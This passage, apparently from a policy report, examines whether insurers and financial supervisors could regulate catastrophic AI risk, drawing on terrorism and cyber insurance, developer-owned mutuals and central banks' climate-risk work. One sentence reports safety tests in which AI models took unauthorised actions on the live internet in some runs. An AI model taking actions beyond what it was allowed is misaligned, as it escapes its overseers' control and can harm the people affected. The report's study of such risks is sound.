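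Evidence from China is mixed. Shiyi Chen and colleagues (2022) found signs of moral hazard among companies that bought environmental liability insurance, while Beibei Shi and colleagues (2023) found that it reduced pollution. Trout considers the second result a weak benefit at best. He argues that insurers make little effort over frequent, minor pollution and much more over oil spills and leaking tanks, where a single claim is expensive. This would reconcile the two findings, but he proposed it after seeing them.

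None of these studies can show how insurers would handle a harm that has never happened. An insurer could check a tank's age and material in a few minutes, and it knew from thousands of earlier leaks why they mattered. It would have no comparable list of risk factors for a frontier model.

### Losses that insurers did not foresee

Before September 2001, American insurers generally covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, even after attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The attacks of 11 September cost the industry $32.5 billion, and many insurers then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. Chicago's O'Hare airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

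Insurers' results were similarly mixed during Covid. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through fairly well, but business interruption insurers lost heavily because they had not expected long lockdowns. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger once they have recognised it, even with poor data, but fail badly when they haven't thought of it. He doubts that governments do any better.

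AI catastrophe falls somewhere between the two. Insurers have heard the warnings about engineered diseases and models that escape control, so they could start studying those. But the list of dangers may be incomplete, and insurers would be as unprepared for a disaster that nobody had listed as they were in 2001.

### The dispute over AI

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat the mistakes of cyber insurance. They doubt that many insurers employ people who could audit an AI system, and they see little agreement on which safeguards work. Insurers might then ask for symbolic measures that help a company in court without improving safety. Schwarcz and Wolff also expect insurers to be wary of selling large policies because losses could be enormous.

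Trout draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same possibility. An insurer with many small claims can wait for data to accumulate, but one that might lose $2 billion in a day can't wait, so it has to model the danger and inspect its customers. Nuclear insurers did this, but American terrorism insurers withdrew.

Schwarcz and Wolff disagree with Trout less than they seem to, because they describe insurers that are free to refuse coverage, while his best cases are insurers that a government pushed into the market. Trout also says that insurers left alone would exclude AI catastrophes and that governments would have to intervene. Both sides want companies to report incidents, and Schwarcz and Wolff think cyber insurers would know far more today if such reporting had begun 20 years earlier.

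Trout and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re differ over whether anyone can assess a frontier developer. Trout points out that testers can attack a live AI system cheaply, which nobody could do to a reactor. According to CSIS, Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that outsiders could not judge frontier models, because developers restrict access to the strongest ones and the public tests have become too easy.

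Testing at least reveals near misses. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. An insurer could learn from such events much as nuclear engineers learned from small failures. No one knows whether these events predict a catastrophe or only a series of minor break-ins.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which writes the safety standard that its insurance customers must meet, so it would probably gain business from a law like the one he proposes. He says he finished the research before he joined. Readers can check his claims about nuclear premiums and loss ratios against published sources. His employer's interest matters more for his forecast that an industry insurer would do serious safety research, because that forecast is a judgment.

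### The market in 2026

In 2026 most insurers were moving away from covering AI risks. CSIS, citing an April story in the technology news site The Information, reports that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for exclusions, most using standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, a company that drafts policy language for the industry.

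W. R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because the plaintiff's complaint mentioned AI. Regulatory approval gives an insurer the option to exclude such claims, and not all will use it. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to do so.

Specialist insurers, by contrast, were offering AI cover on a small scale, with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers the higher limit if the customer passes quarterly tests by an outside evaluator. OpenAI's cover of about $300 million, which the broker Aon arranged, was an exception. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount from its own funds to settle one copyright case.

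These amounts are tiny compared with the losses from a catastrophe. A $50 million policy would cover 5% of $1 billion, the level of damage at which SB 53 counts an incident as catastrophic.

The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's think tank, surveyed 600 business customers in six countries. Over 90% wanted cover for generative AI, most often for cybersecurity. More than 60% of medium and large firms believed their existing policies already included it, but many of them may not have this cover after their next renewal.

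The association also assessed generative AI against nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, published in 1982 for judging whether insurers can cover a risk. CSIS relies on this assessment but gives two versions of it. In one passage, AI fails on maximum possible loss, loss frequency and information asymmetry (the insurer knowing less than the customer), and has trouble with the other six criteria. In another, it fails three criteria, with average loss replacing loss frequency, struggles with five and does well on one.

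The Geneva Association's summary supports the second list of failures: maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. The association expects losses to be frequent enough in the medium term for insurers to see sufficient claims. It also warns that the ratings are subjective and that people could disagree about where a serious difficulty becomes a failure.

Neither count settles whether insurers could cover an AI catastrophe, because the association was considering the losses businesses suffer from using AI, such as those from bad advice or copyright claims. Chatbot errors are frequent enough that insurers will eventually have data on them, but a disaster that kills thousands would fail on loss frequency as well.

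CSIS also overstates the retreat in one respect. In its table of 14 AI risks against eight kinds of policy, 90 of the 112 combinations count as excluded. The table is adapted from a 2023 Aon document, so it predates the recent exclusions. Many of the excluded combinations are also unsurprising, since nobody expects insurance against employment claims to cover patent infringement.

Exclusions might make some companies more careful. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, argues that businesses facing AI losses on their own will have a stronger reason to adopt safety standards. In theory this is right, because a company without insurance bears its own losses. But no insurer inspects it either, and if it goes bankrupt its victims get little.

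### "The Regulator No One Elected"

Suppose insurers will cover hospitals that use AI for diagnosis only if a doctor reviews every result. Hospitals adopt the rule because they can't operate without insurance. A court hearing a negligence case against an uninsured clinic then compares the clinic's practice with what hospitals normally do, and finds that it fell short. The insurers' condition has become close to law, even for a clinic that never signed a policy.

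An agency would usually have to consult the public on such a rule and defend it in court, but an insurer can change the condition at renewal without disclosing why, and patients have no way to object.

Insurers can argue that their authority rests on consent, because customers agree to a contract and can look for another insurer if they dislike the terms. This is a fair defence of an unusual condition in one policy, but it is weaker when dozens of insurers adopt the same wording from the same drafting company, much as insurers a century ago shared "advisory" rates. It also does not apply to third parties, who did not agree to the contract.

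State insurance commissioners provide some public control over insurers. Voters elect the commissioner in 11 states, and the governor usually appoints one elsewhere. Commissioners check that insurers can pay claims and treat customers fairly, and they review the wording of many policies and the prices of some. They can reject an exclusion that is misleading or breaks state law. But they generally do not tell insurers which risks to cover, and they seldom review the questions underwriters ask or the safety measures they demand.

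They would have even less control over cover for frontier developers, which matters most to the public. Trout expects this cover to come first from surplus-lines insurers, which specialise in unusual risks and generally don't need a commissioner's approval for their wording or prices. A developer that insured itself through a captive, an insurer it owns, would also file less with regulators.

But insurers currently have little power over frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are insured for far less than they could owe and have kept operating. CSIS's description fits businesses that use AI, especially small ones whose customers require proof of insurance. Compulsory cover would extend insurers' power to developers. The law would then need to give developers that are refused cover a right to reasons and an appeal, and give the public some say in the standards.

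### An insurer owned by AI developers

Trout would prefer that developers jointly own their insurer. He writes that nearly all the prominent successes of regulation by insurance involve mutuals, whose members have the expertise to judge one another and save money when there are fewer accidents.

His precedents often differ from AI in who suffers the harm. The homeowners who joined America's first fire-insurance mutual in Philadelphia in 1752 were protecting their own houses. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the reactor owners' mutual, pays for damage to its members' own plants, while American Nuclear Insurers, which covers harm to the public, belongs to insurance companies. The mutuals that insure large law firms are closer to the AI case, since clients bear much of the harm when a lawyer is careless. But a client can sue or change firms, whereas the victims of an engineered disease would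 have had no dealings with the developer.

If AI developers owned their insurer, the effect of capture, in which an industry bends its regulator to its own interests, would depend on the size of the accident. Suppose five developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its members, with a $2 billion limit. Each would want the others to avoid a $1 billion accident, because each would pay a share. If a disaster did $100 billion of damage, the mutual would still pay only $2 billion, so its members would bear just 2% of the damage through it. They would also share an interest in low premiums, secrecy and rules that did not delay their products. For the largest disasters, the mutual would therefore have little more reason for caution than its members already had.

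Antitrust law complicates the mutual's main sanction, which is exclusion. The McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts much of the insurance business from federal antitrust law, but the exemption does not cover boycotts, so Trout notes that a mutual could not exclude a developer arbitrarily. It would need published standards and evidence that the developer had broken them. These requirements would protect a small rival from a cartel, but they would also give a reckless member grounds for a long legal fight.

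Legislators could require independent directors and public standards, and could let a commissioner overrule the board. Nuclear power has a stronger remedy, because reactor owners inspect one another knowing that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a plant. No equivalent agency licenses American AI developers.

### Crowding out, and the power to overrule

Some critics fear that private rules will replace public ones. If insurers seem to be managing AI risk, legislators may see no need for an agency, and the people who could staff one will go to work for insurers. Companies can then argue against new laws by saying they already meet their insurer's standard.

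The history of cyber insurance gives this fear some support. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that mandatory incident reporting could have begun 20 years earlier if regulators had not assumed that insurers would collect the data. CSIS instead sees insurers as filling a gap left by Congress, which had debated cybersecurity law since the mid-1990s but passed only narrow measures. Both accounts could be partly true, and neither shows what Congress would have done without cyber insurance.

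Private standards have also led to public ones. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, recounts how American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, nearly a decade before the federal government acted on car safety. (Dattani and Kvist founded the company that employs Trout.) Insurers later lobbied the government to require airbags. They profited from a law that made every car safer, including cars they did not insure.

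Insurers would have that incentive for AI only if they carried enough of the risk to want the law. An insurer that excludes AI from its cover has no reason to lobby for safer models. Riedenstein describes how European policymakers withdrew a proposed AI liability law while insurers were asking to limit their cover, and she doubts that insurers could entirely replace regulators.

Defenders of private rules first cite speed. CSIS calls insurance the only regulator that kept pace with cyber threats. Insurers do withdraw coverage quickly, and commissioners approved the AI exclusions within months, but cyber insurers took about two decades to build useful standards.

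A better argument is that insurers' conditions are easier to reverse than laws. Most commercial policies last a year, so an insurer can drop a foolish condition at the next renewal, while a foolish statute may survive for decades. But insurers can drop a sensible condition just as easily. They tend to cut prices when they compete hard for customers, and Trout acknowledges that this pressure may weaken their efforts to prevent losses.

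The strongest defence of private insurers' power over AI is that a legislature can overrule them whenever it wants to. In November 2002, for example, Congress voided the terrorism exclusions then in force and required insurers to offer terrorism cover, backed by federal money. Public supervisors are also criticised as unaccountable, and the answer to both criticisms depends on legislators being willing to intervene.

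Congress acted on terrorism insurance 14 months after the September 11 attacks, once construction projects had stalled for lack of coverage. A member of Congress who wanted to overrule insurers' AI exclusions would have to begin by collecting the filings state by state. According to CSIS, nobody has compiled a national record of the exclusions that states have approved, not even the US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office.

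## How climate risk entered financial supervision and where it was withdrawn

From 2015, central banks and bank supervisors brought climate change into their work by treating it as a source of financial losses, although most of their laws do not mention it. They now approach AI the same way. By 2025 the American agencies had abandoned most of their climate work, while the European Central Bank (ECB) was fining banks that neglected climate risk.

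### From a speech to supervisory expectations

Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), made the argument to insurers at Lloyd's of London in September 2015. Carney (2015), in *Breaking the Tragedy of the Horizon*, described three kinds of risk:

- Physical risk: floods and storms damage property, which raises insurance claims and lowers the value of financial assets.
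- Liability risk: people harmed by climate change sue the companies they blame, and those companies' insurers have to pay.
- Transition risk: new laws or technology suddenly make assets such as coal reserves worth much less.

The "horizon" in the title is how far ahead each institution looks. Carney put it at two to three years for monetary policy and about a decade for financial stability. The worst damage from climate change would come later. By the time climate change became a pressing problem for financial stability, it might be too late to prevent.

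Carney could point out that G20 finance ministers had asked the FSB earlier that year to consider the subject. He said that governments must choose climate policy. Some people wanted lower capital requirements for green lending, but he called the idea flawed because history showed the danger of using prudential rules for other ends. He proposed instead that companies disclose their carbon emissions and their plans, and that stress tests show which firms were exposed.

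The FSB set up a disclosure task force that December under Michael Bloomberg, and in 2017 the task force published 11 recommendations on what companies should report. The recommendations were voluntary until governments, including Britain's, turned them into legal duties for large companies. In December 2017 eight central banks and supervisors founded the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), which required no legislation to join and writes shared scenarios and guidance.

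Supervisors then set out how they expected banks to manage climate risk. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) did so in April 2019, relying on its general objective of keeping firms safe and sound. The ECB followed in November 2020 with a guide containing 13 expectations on matters such as governance, lending and disclosure. The guide was not binding, but *Legitimising green monetary policies* (Aguila and Wullweber, 2024) describes how the ECB increased the pressure on banks to follow it. In 2021 the ECB asked 112 institutions to compare their practices with the guide and write plans to improve. Most fell far short, so the ECB gave each bank its own timetable, with full compliance due by the end of 2024.

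A supervisor can turn a suggestion into an order without any new law, because banking law already lets it order a bank to fix weak risk management, whatever the risk. Once the supervisor decides that climate change is a material risk, a bank that cannot measure its exposure has weak risk management.

### Scenarios, bond purchases and fines

In its first climate scenario exercise, in 2021 and 2022, the Bank of England asked large banks and insurers to estimate their losses over 30 years under three scenarios, in which governments acted early, acted late and abruptly from 2031, or did nothing more. The Bank concluded that climate losses could cut firms' annual profits by an average of 10% to 15%, and said it would not use the results to set capital requirements. The ECB tested 104 banks in 2022 and estimated short-term losses of about €70 billion at 41 of them. The Federal Reserve ran a smaller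 exercise with the six largest American banks in 2023, which also had no effect on capital requirements.

The ECB went further in its own bond purchases. It had been buying corporate bonds since 2016 to stimulate the economy, roughly in proportion to the bonds on the market. Heavy industry and energy companies issue many bonds, so the ECB's portfolio was weighted towards polluters. From October 2022, when it reinvested the proceeds of maturing bonds, it favoured companies that scored better on past emissions, emissions targets and climate disclosure.

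The ECB justified the tilt mainly as protection for its balance sheet, although its announcement also listed support for the green transition. The tilt lapsed when the ECB stopped reinvesting at the end of 2024. In July 2025 the ECB announced that, from the second half of 2026, it would assign a lower value to some corporate bonds from issuers exposed to transition risk when banks offered them as security for ECB loans. It again described this as protection against losses.

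The ECB turned to fines last. It can charge a bank that ignores a binding decision up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. In November 2025 it charged the Spanish bank Abanca €187,650 for failing to assess its climate and environmental risks on time. In February 2026 it charged Crédit Agricole, a much larger French bank, about €7.6 million for a similar delay. The ECB penalised both banks for late assessments, not for lending to polluters.

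### What the mandates said

Dikau and Volz (2021), in *Central bank mandates, sustainability objectives and the promotion of green finance*, examined the legal objectives of 135 central banks and found that only 12%, or about 16 banks, had an explicit objective to promote sustainable growth or development. Another 40% had a duty to support their government's policies, which usually include climate goals. The remaining 65 banks had neither.

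Even the 12% figure probably overstates what legislators intended. Dikau and Volz point out that most of these laws date from before climate change was a major political issue, and that in many developing countries "sustainable" originally referred to broader economic development. Fiji's central bank must protect the currency in the interest of "balanced and sustainable economic growth". In 2012 it required banks to hold loans to farming and renewable energy equal to set shares of their deposits. The share for renewable energy was 2%.

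Dikau and Volz think every central bank should protect the financial system from climate damage, because climate change can disrupt prices and banks whatever the law says about sustainability. They treat promoting green finance differently, accepting that about half of central banks have no mandate for it and that giving them one is a political decision. In *Central Banks and Climate Change*, a legal paper from the International Monetary Fund, Tamez, Weenink and Yoshinaga (2024) start from the rule that central banks may act only within their mandates. They warn that climate work under a vague or missing mandate could damage a central bank's autonomy and credibility.

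The ECB's mandate under the EU treaties is to keep prices stable and, without prejudice to that, to support the EU's general economic policies. Aguila and Wullweber read the 126 speeches from 2018 to 2022 in which members of the ECB's Executive Board discussed climate or environmental issues. They summarise the ECB's position on these issues as moving from "not our business" to "financial risk" to "part of our primary mandate".

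In 2018 Yves Mersch, a member of the ECB's board, called the financing of climate solutions "somewhat remote from the primary mandate". He argued that favouring green companies in bond purchases would be industrial policy and might expose the ECB to lawsuits. Most of his colleagues preferred to describe climate change as a danger to banks. In 2020 Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, said that addressing it was not mission creep because "climate change is also a price stability risk". By 2022 the most common argument at the ECB was that droughts, dependence on gas and the cost of new technology would push up prices.

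Speeches on the subject rose from 6 in 2018 to 45 in 2021, but only 37 of the 126 explicitly mentioned a mandate, and many of those did not specify which one. The price-stability argument also produced no new policy, since the tilt and the supervisory guide were both justified by financial risk. Aguila and Wullweber think the argument could one day support cheap central bank loans for renewable energy. It is hard to know how much weight the speakers gave it, because central bankers may use the strongest available legal argument while acting for a different reason.

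### The American withdrawal

The Federal Reserve left the NGFS on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. The Federal Reserve (2025) said the network's work had broadened into issues "outside of the Board's statutory mandate". The governors voted 5–0 to withdraw, with two abstaining (Yung, *Federal Reserve Withdraws From Climate Consortium*). Republicans in Congress had criticised the membership (Associated Press, *Federal Reserve says it will leave climate change organization*, 2025).

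The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, withdrew from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) four days after the Federal Reserve and also cited its mandate, according to Mayer Brown's *Federal Reserve and FDIC Withdraw From the Network* (2025). The NGFS (2025) regretted the Federal Reserve's decision. It noted that the Federal Reserve had been its 96th member and had led none of its work, and that the network still had 143 members.

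The agencies then withdrew their own guidance. In October 2023 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had jointly issued principles on climate risk for institutions with more than $100 billion in assets. The OCC withdrew from the principles on 31 March 2025. On 16 October all three agencies announced the principles' withdrawal in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce withdrawal of principles for climate-related financial risk management* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Fed, FDIC Withdraw Climate-Related Financial Risk Standards* (2025) attributed the change to pressure from Trump and Republican lawmakers.

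In the Federal Reserve's *Rescission of Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk Management for Large Financial Institutions*, the agencies called the principles unnecessary, because existing safety rules already require banks to manage all material risks, and said they could distract from other risks. The agencies did not deny having the power to issue the principles. A footnote adds that neither the principles nor their withdrawal requires or forbids a bank to consider any particular risk. An American bank with many mortgages on a flood-prone coast must still manage that risk, but its examiner no longer has a document that lists what good management involves.

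### The end of the net-zero alliances

In 2021 Carney helped launch an umbrella group for private financial firms that pledged to bring the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050. It included the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, and the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance joined soon afterwards.

The insurers' alliance failed first. In January 2023 it published a protocol for setting targets, which members had to meet that summer. Munich Re left in March, citing antitrust risk. In May, 23 Republican state attorneys general wrote to the members suggesting that the agreement might break antitrust law, because competitors were jointly deciding how to treat customers. More than half of the roughly 30 members left within months, and the alliance closed in April 2024, although no court had ruled it illegal.

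The Net-Zero Banking Alliance lasted longer, although state attorneys general and a House committee investigated its members too. The six largest American banks left between December 2024 and early January 2025, and large Canadian, Japanese and British banks followed. The alliance loosened its temperature goal in April 2025 to keep its remaining members, but it ceased operations in October. A threat of litigation from American states had already changed what European insurers would agree to, since most of them also do business in the United States.

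### Britain's changing remit

Ministers can change the Bank of England's priorities by letter. The Bank of England Act 1998 gives the Bank's policy committees the objective of supporting the government's economic policy, subject to price or financial stability, and the chancellor writes to them each year to define that policy. DiLeo (2024) recounts in *Political Uncertainty in Central Bank Responses to Climate Change* that Andrew Bailey, the governor, had sought a reference to climate change in these letters. Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, added net zero in March 2021, and that November the Bank began to favour greener companies in its corporate bond purchases.

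Jeremy Hunt, who became chancellor in October 2022, dropped climate change from the Financial Policy Committee's letter in 2023, though Hunt's (2023) *Monetary Policy Remit* for the Bank's interest-rate committee still listed "delivering Net Zero" among the government's reforms. Bailey told a House of Lords committee that after the letter changed, the Bank reduced its climate staff and resources and moved its attention to operational and cyber risks, according to Claeys, Poensgen and colleagues, who wanted the new Labour government to reverse the change.

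In November 2024, the UK Chancellor's *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee* (Reeves, 2024) defined the government's strategy to include a faster transition to a "climate resilient, nature positive and net zero economy". Her letter to the Financial Policy Committee stressed nature-related risks to financial stability, according to MLex's *UK financial regulators told growth, climate, financial inclusion are priorities* (2024). A year later, her *Remit and Recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (Reeves, 2025) again named climate change as a challenge.

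In October 2026 a new chancellor, John Healey, sent the committee a covering letter with a paragraph on the risks of AI and none on climate change. HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026) shows that the formal statement of economic policy attached to the letter kept the net zero wording. Climate change therefore remains part of the policy the Bank must support, but it seems to have become a lower priority.

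The Bank has continued its climate work within these limits. In December 2025 the PRA replaced its 2019 climate expectations with more detailed ones. The Bank of England (2026) says its climate strategy covers climate risks only so far as they matter to its mission and reflect its committees' objectives and remits. BusinessGreen's *Climate risks 'no longer peripheral' to inflation and monetary policy* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Swati Dhingra, who helps to set interest rates, called climate risks "no longer peripheral" to inflation but warned that higher rates cannot cure a shortage of energy or food. Her warning weakens the price-stability argument for a climate policy, because raising rates is a central bank's main tool against inflation.

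### Why the Federal Reserve and the ECB parted ways

The usual explanation is legal. Congress directs the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, and gives it no general duty to support the government's economic policy. The ECB has such a duty, and since 2021 a European law has committed the EU to net zero emissions by 2050. An ECB official can therefore cite a decision by elected legislators to justify climate measures. Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve's chair, told a conference in January 2023 that "we are not, and we will not be, a 'climate policymaker'".

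The two central banks also held different assets. The ECB owned hundreds of billions of euros of corporate bonds, so it had to decide which companies' bonds to buy, and buying in proportion to the market favoured polluters. The Federal Reserve normally buys only government bonds and federally backed mortgage securities, so it rarely faced that choice.

But the law cannot explain why the Federal Reserve joined the network and then left. It joined in December 2020, weeks after Joe Biden won the presidency, and left days before his term ended. Its statute and its chair were the same on both dates. The official reason may still be partly true, since the network had expanded from climate into wider damage to nature. DiLeo also cites the Bank of Japan, which has no duty like the ECB's to support government policy, yet in 2021 began lending to banks at zero interest to finance climate-friendly projects.

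Political protection matters more than the wording of the mandate. Congress can rewrite the Federal Reserve's statute by ordinary legislation and summon the Fed chair before its committees. Changing the ECB's treaty mandate requires the agreement of all 27 EU countries. A Fed governor who offended the majority party therefore had more to lose.

Inflation then pushed the two sides further apart. *Climate change governance by central banks in an era of interlocking crises* (Best, Paterson and colleagues, 2026) describes how, after 2021, critics faulted central banks for working on climate change when they should have been controlling prices. In Europe, where the war in Ukraine had made gas extremely expensive, ECB board member Isabel Schnabel could use the same inflation to argue for leaving fossil fuels sooner.

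### What the climate measures achieved

Supervisors changed how banks manage climate risk. In the ECB's 2022 stress test, about 60% of banks had no framework for testing climate risk, and only about 20% considered it when granting loans. By the end of that year, the ECB judged that 85% had at least basic practices in most areas, although it found blind spots at 96% of banks.

The evidence on lending is weaker. Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez compared European banks that had joined the net-zero alliance with banks that had not. Both groups lent less to the high-emission sectors that members had targeted, and the study could rule out a difference of more than about 3%. Companies that borrowed from members were no more likely to set climate targets.

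A legal duty to disclose seems to have had a larger effect. A 2015 French law required insurers, pension funds and asset managers to report how they dealt with climate risk. Jean-Stéphane Mésonnier and Benoît Nguyen found that these investors then cut their holdings of fossil fuel companies' securities by about 40% relative to investors the law did not cover. But other investors bought the securities, so the companies did not necessarily have less money to spend on drilling.

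The ECB reported that the carbon intensity of its new corporate bond purchases, meaning the issuers' emissions relative to their revenue, fell by more than 65% after it began tilting purchases toward cleaner companies. The fall does not show that any company became cleaner. The world's 65 largest banks provided $869 billion to fossil fuel companies in 2024, about $160 billion more than in 2023, according to a yearly count by environmental groups.

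Supervisors can reply that they never aimed to cut emissions and should answer only for whether banks understand their exposure to climate risk. By that standard, the European work has been a moderate success. It has improved paperwork and risk models at banks but has had no clear effect on the companies causing the danger, so copying it may not make AI developers safer.

### Can financial risk carry a policy aim?

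Lagarde said in 2021 that central banks were not leading the response to climate change but still had a role in combating it. A supervisor who talks about financial risk may therefore also want lower emissions. When both goals call for the same measure, nobody can tell from the measure which goal motivated it.

When politics changes, protecting banks from losses and cutting emissions can require different actions. If a government cancels a planned carbon tax, loans to coal companies become safer, so a supervisor concerned only with bank losses should relax its demands on them, even though cutting emissions would call for tighter ones. Floods would also become more likely over the following decades, but a bank can protect itself by refusing mortgages near the coast, which cuts no emissions. A supervisor can therefore pursue a policy aim in the name of managing risk only while both require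 the same action. Once they conflict, it must either drop the aim or admit to it.

The same can happen with AI. Suppose a developer altered a model so that it could no longer help anyone attack a bank but could still help someone make a pathogen. A supervisor who had used cyber risk to gain influence over the developer would then have no financial reason to keep pressing the developer.

### Judgements inside the scenarios

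The figures from a scenario exercise depend on choices, such as how much weight to give the future, even though they look like measurements. A loss of £100 billion in 30 years is worth about £74 billion today at a discount rate of 1% a year, and about £23 billion at 5%. Economists disagree about the right rate partly for ethical reasons, because it affects how much the present generation should pay to protect later ones.

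Some of the inputs can be wrong. In 2024 the NGFS based its estimates of climate damage on a paper in *Nature* by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz. Other researchers found that faulty data for Uzbekistan had driven much of the result, and Kotz and his colleagues retracted the paper in December 2025.

Critics could find that error because the data were public, and the Bank of England also published its scenarios' assumptions. Publication is the best protection against hidden judgements, but AI scenarios would be harder to publish. A detailed scenario of how a model might help someone disable a payment system or spread a disease could itself help attackers. A supervisor would therefore have good reasons to keep parts of it secret, which would give outsiders less chance to contest it.

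The choice of what to count would matter most. A scenario that reported only financial losses would rank the engineered disease from the earlier example below a serious cyberattack, and a minister who read the results might not realise the supervisor had left out the deaths.

### How easily each measure could be undone

The American reversal suggests that measures supervisors adopt without a statute can be withdrawn after an election, though a statute is only one of several things that affect how long a measure lasts.

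| Measure | Legal ground | Who can reverse it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve's NGFS membership | Vote of its board | Its board | Ended January 2025 |
| American climate principles | General bank-safety law | The three agencies | Withdrawn October 2025 |
| Net zero in the Bank of England's remit | 1998 Act, through a yearly letter | The chancellor | Kept in the policy statement |
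| ECB's supervisory guide | General EU supervision law | The ECB | In use, with fines |
| EU duty on banks to plan for environmental risks | 2024 directive | The European Parliament and governments | In force |
| ECB's duty to support EU policies | Treaty | All 27 member states | Unchanged |

Britain's remit is backed by statute, but Jeremy Hunt, then chancellor, dropped climate change from a remit letter in 2023 even though there had been no election. The ECB's guide on climate risk has survived because the ECB is hard to pressure, although no climate statute backs the guide. Since 2024 an EU directive has also required banks to plan for environmental risks, so legislators have now endorsed much of what the supervisors began.

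Legislation can be weakened too. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to limit sustainability reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, which leaves banks with less information about smaller borrowers. That change took months of public bargaining between the Parliament and the member states, whereas the Federal Reserve withdrew its climate guidance with one vote and a two-sentence statement.

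Private agreements were the least durable. An insurer owned by AI developers would face the same antitrust threat that broke the insurers' alliance, and its members might leave as soon as an attorney general wrote to them, unless Congress had already protected the arrangement. Unlike the alliance's members, though, they would have their own money at stake in one another's accidents.

Healey's 2026 letter gives the Bank of England some political backing to study the risks of AI in finance. The letter contains no request to reduce catastrophic risk, and Healey's successor could leave AI out of the next one. A future chancellor could instead make the safety of frontier models part of the government's economic policy, which would give the Bank a reason to consider it wherever this did not conflict with financial stability. The Bank would still have no power to stop a developer from training a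 model.

### Where AI differs from climate change

Banks are useful intermediaries in climate policy because millions of companies burn fossil fuels and no government can inspect them all. The case for working through banks is weaker for AI, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and an agency with a few hundred staff could deal with each of them directly.

AI also changes faster than climate risk. Five years passed between the ECB's climate guide and its first fine. After Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in the spring of 2026, the ECB demanded action plans from banks within months, but it used existing cyber rules. Rules written specifically for frontier models might be out of date before the first deadline.

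Climate policy can use a tonne of carbon dioxide as a common unit because it warms the planet equally wherever it comes from. A bank can therefore add up the emissions it finances and compare this year with last. AI risk has no comparable unit. Legislators use the computing power used in training as a proxy for danger because it is easy to count, but a small model trained on biological data may be more dangerous than a large one that writes office emails. A supervisor that tilted its purchases towards "safer" developers would have no reliable way to rank them.

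Experts also agree less about AI risk than about climate risk. Climate scientists overwhelmingly accept that human activity is warming the planet and disagree mainly about how fast and how severely. AI researchers disagree about whether a catastrophe is a realistic prospect. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, led by Katja Grace, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and individual answers varied widely. A central bank could justify acting on climate risk by pointing to the scientific consensus, but to act on AI risk it would have to choose between conflicting expert views.

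### Acting before anyone can measure the risk

In a 2021 article in *Ecological Economics*, the economists Hugues Chenet, Josh Ryan-Collins and Frank van Lerven argued that poor measurement of climate risk is a reason for supervisors to do more. They describe climate-related financial risk as radically uncertain, meaning that nobody can attach reliable probabilities to the outcomes. The climate may pass tipping points that have no precedent, and the losses depend on what governments, companies and supervisors decide to do.

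Disclosure and stress tests rest on the assumption that better data will eventually let markets price the risk. If that never happens, waiting for the data means doing nothing while the damage becomes irreversible. Chenet and his colleagues therefore recommend a precautionary approach, in which financial authorities use all their tools to steer money away from clearly harmful activities without first calculating the expected loss. They see a precedent in the rules adopted after the 2008 crisis that make banks build up capital in good times, although no one can predict the next crash.

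The running example shows why precaution appeals to people worried about AI. The $200 million safety measure was worth buying because the $500 billion disaster it prevented had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year. If the chance were one in 100,000, the expected harm would be only $5 million a year and the measure would not be worth buying. When nobody can say which probability is closer, cost-benefit analysis can't determine whether to buy the measure, but a precautionary approach can, because it bases the decision on the worst case.

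Critics answer that almost any policy has a worst case. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids both action and inaction, because regulation creates its own dangers. The economist John Cochrane thinks the financial risk from climate change is largely a pretext. Lars Peter Hansen, a Nobel laureate who studies uncertainty, takes the risk seriously but has warned that hastily devised climate policies could damage central banks' reputations. A supervisor who says the losses are unknowable also faces a legal difficulty, having not shown that the risk passes the financial materiality test.

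The rules adopted after 2008 are a weaker precedent than they seem for steering credit away from one industry. To do that, a regulator has to know that the industry is the source of the risk, whereas extra capital protects a bank against any kind of loss, even if the regulator does not know where the next one will come from.

Supervisors know that burning less coal reduces warming under every scenario, even if no one can say by how much. For AI, the safer direction is in dispute, since the wider access that the European Systemic Risk Board wants for defenders could also put dangerous models in more hands. A precautionary supervisor could find a worst case in either widening or restricting access.

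Some measures, such as protecting models from theft and promptly reporting serious incidents, make sense whichever side is right. Defenders lose nothing if a model stays secure. A supervisor could ask a developer that sells to banks for both measures on ordinary grounds of operational resilience, without relying on the precautionary argument.

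## Legal limits on regulating through banks and insurers

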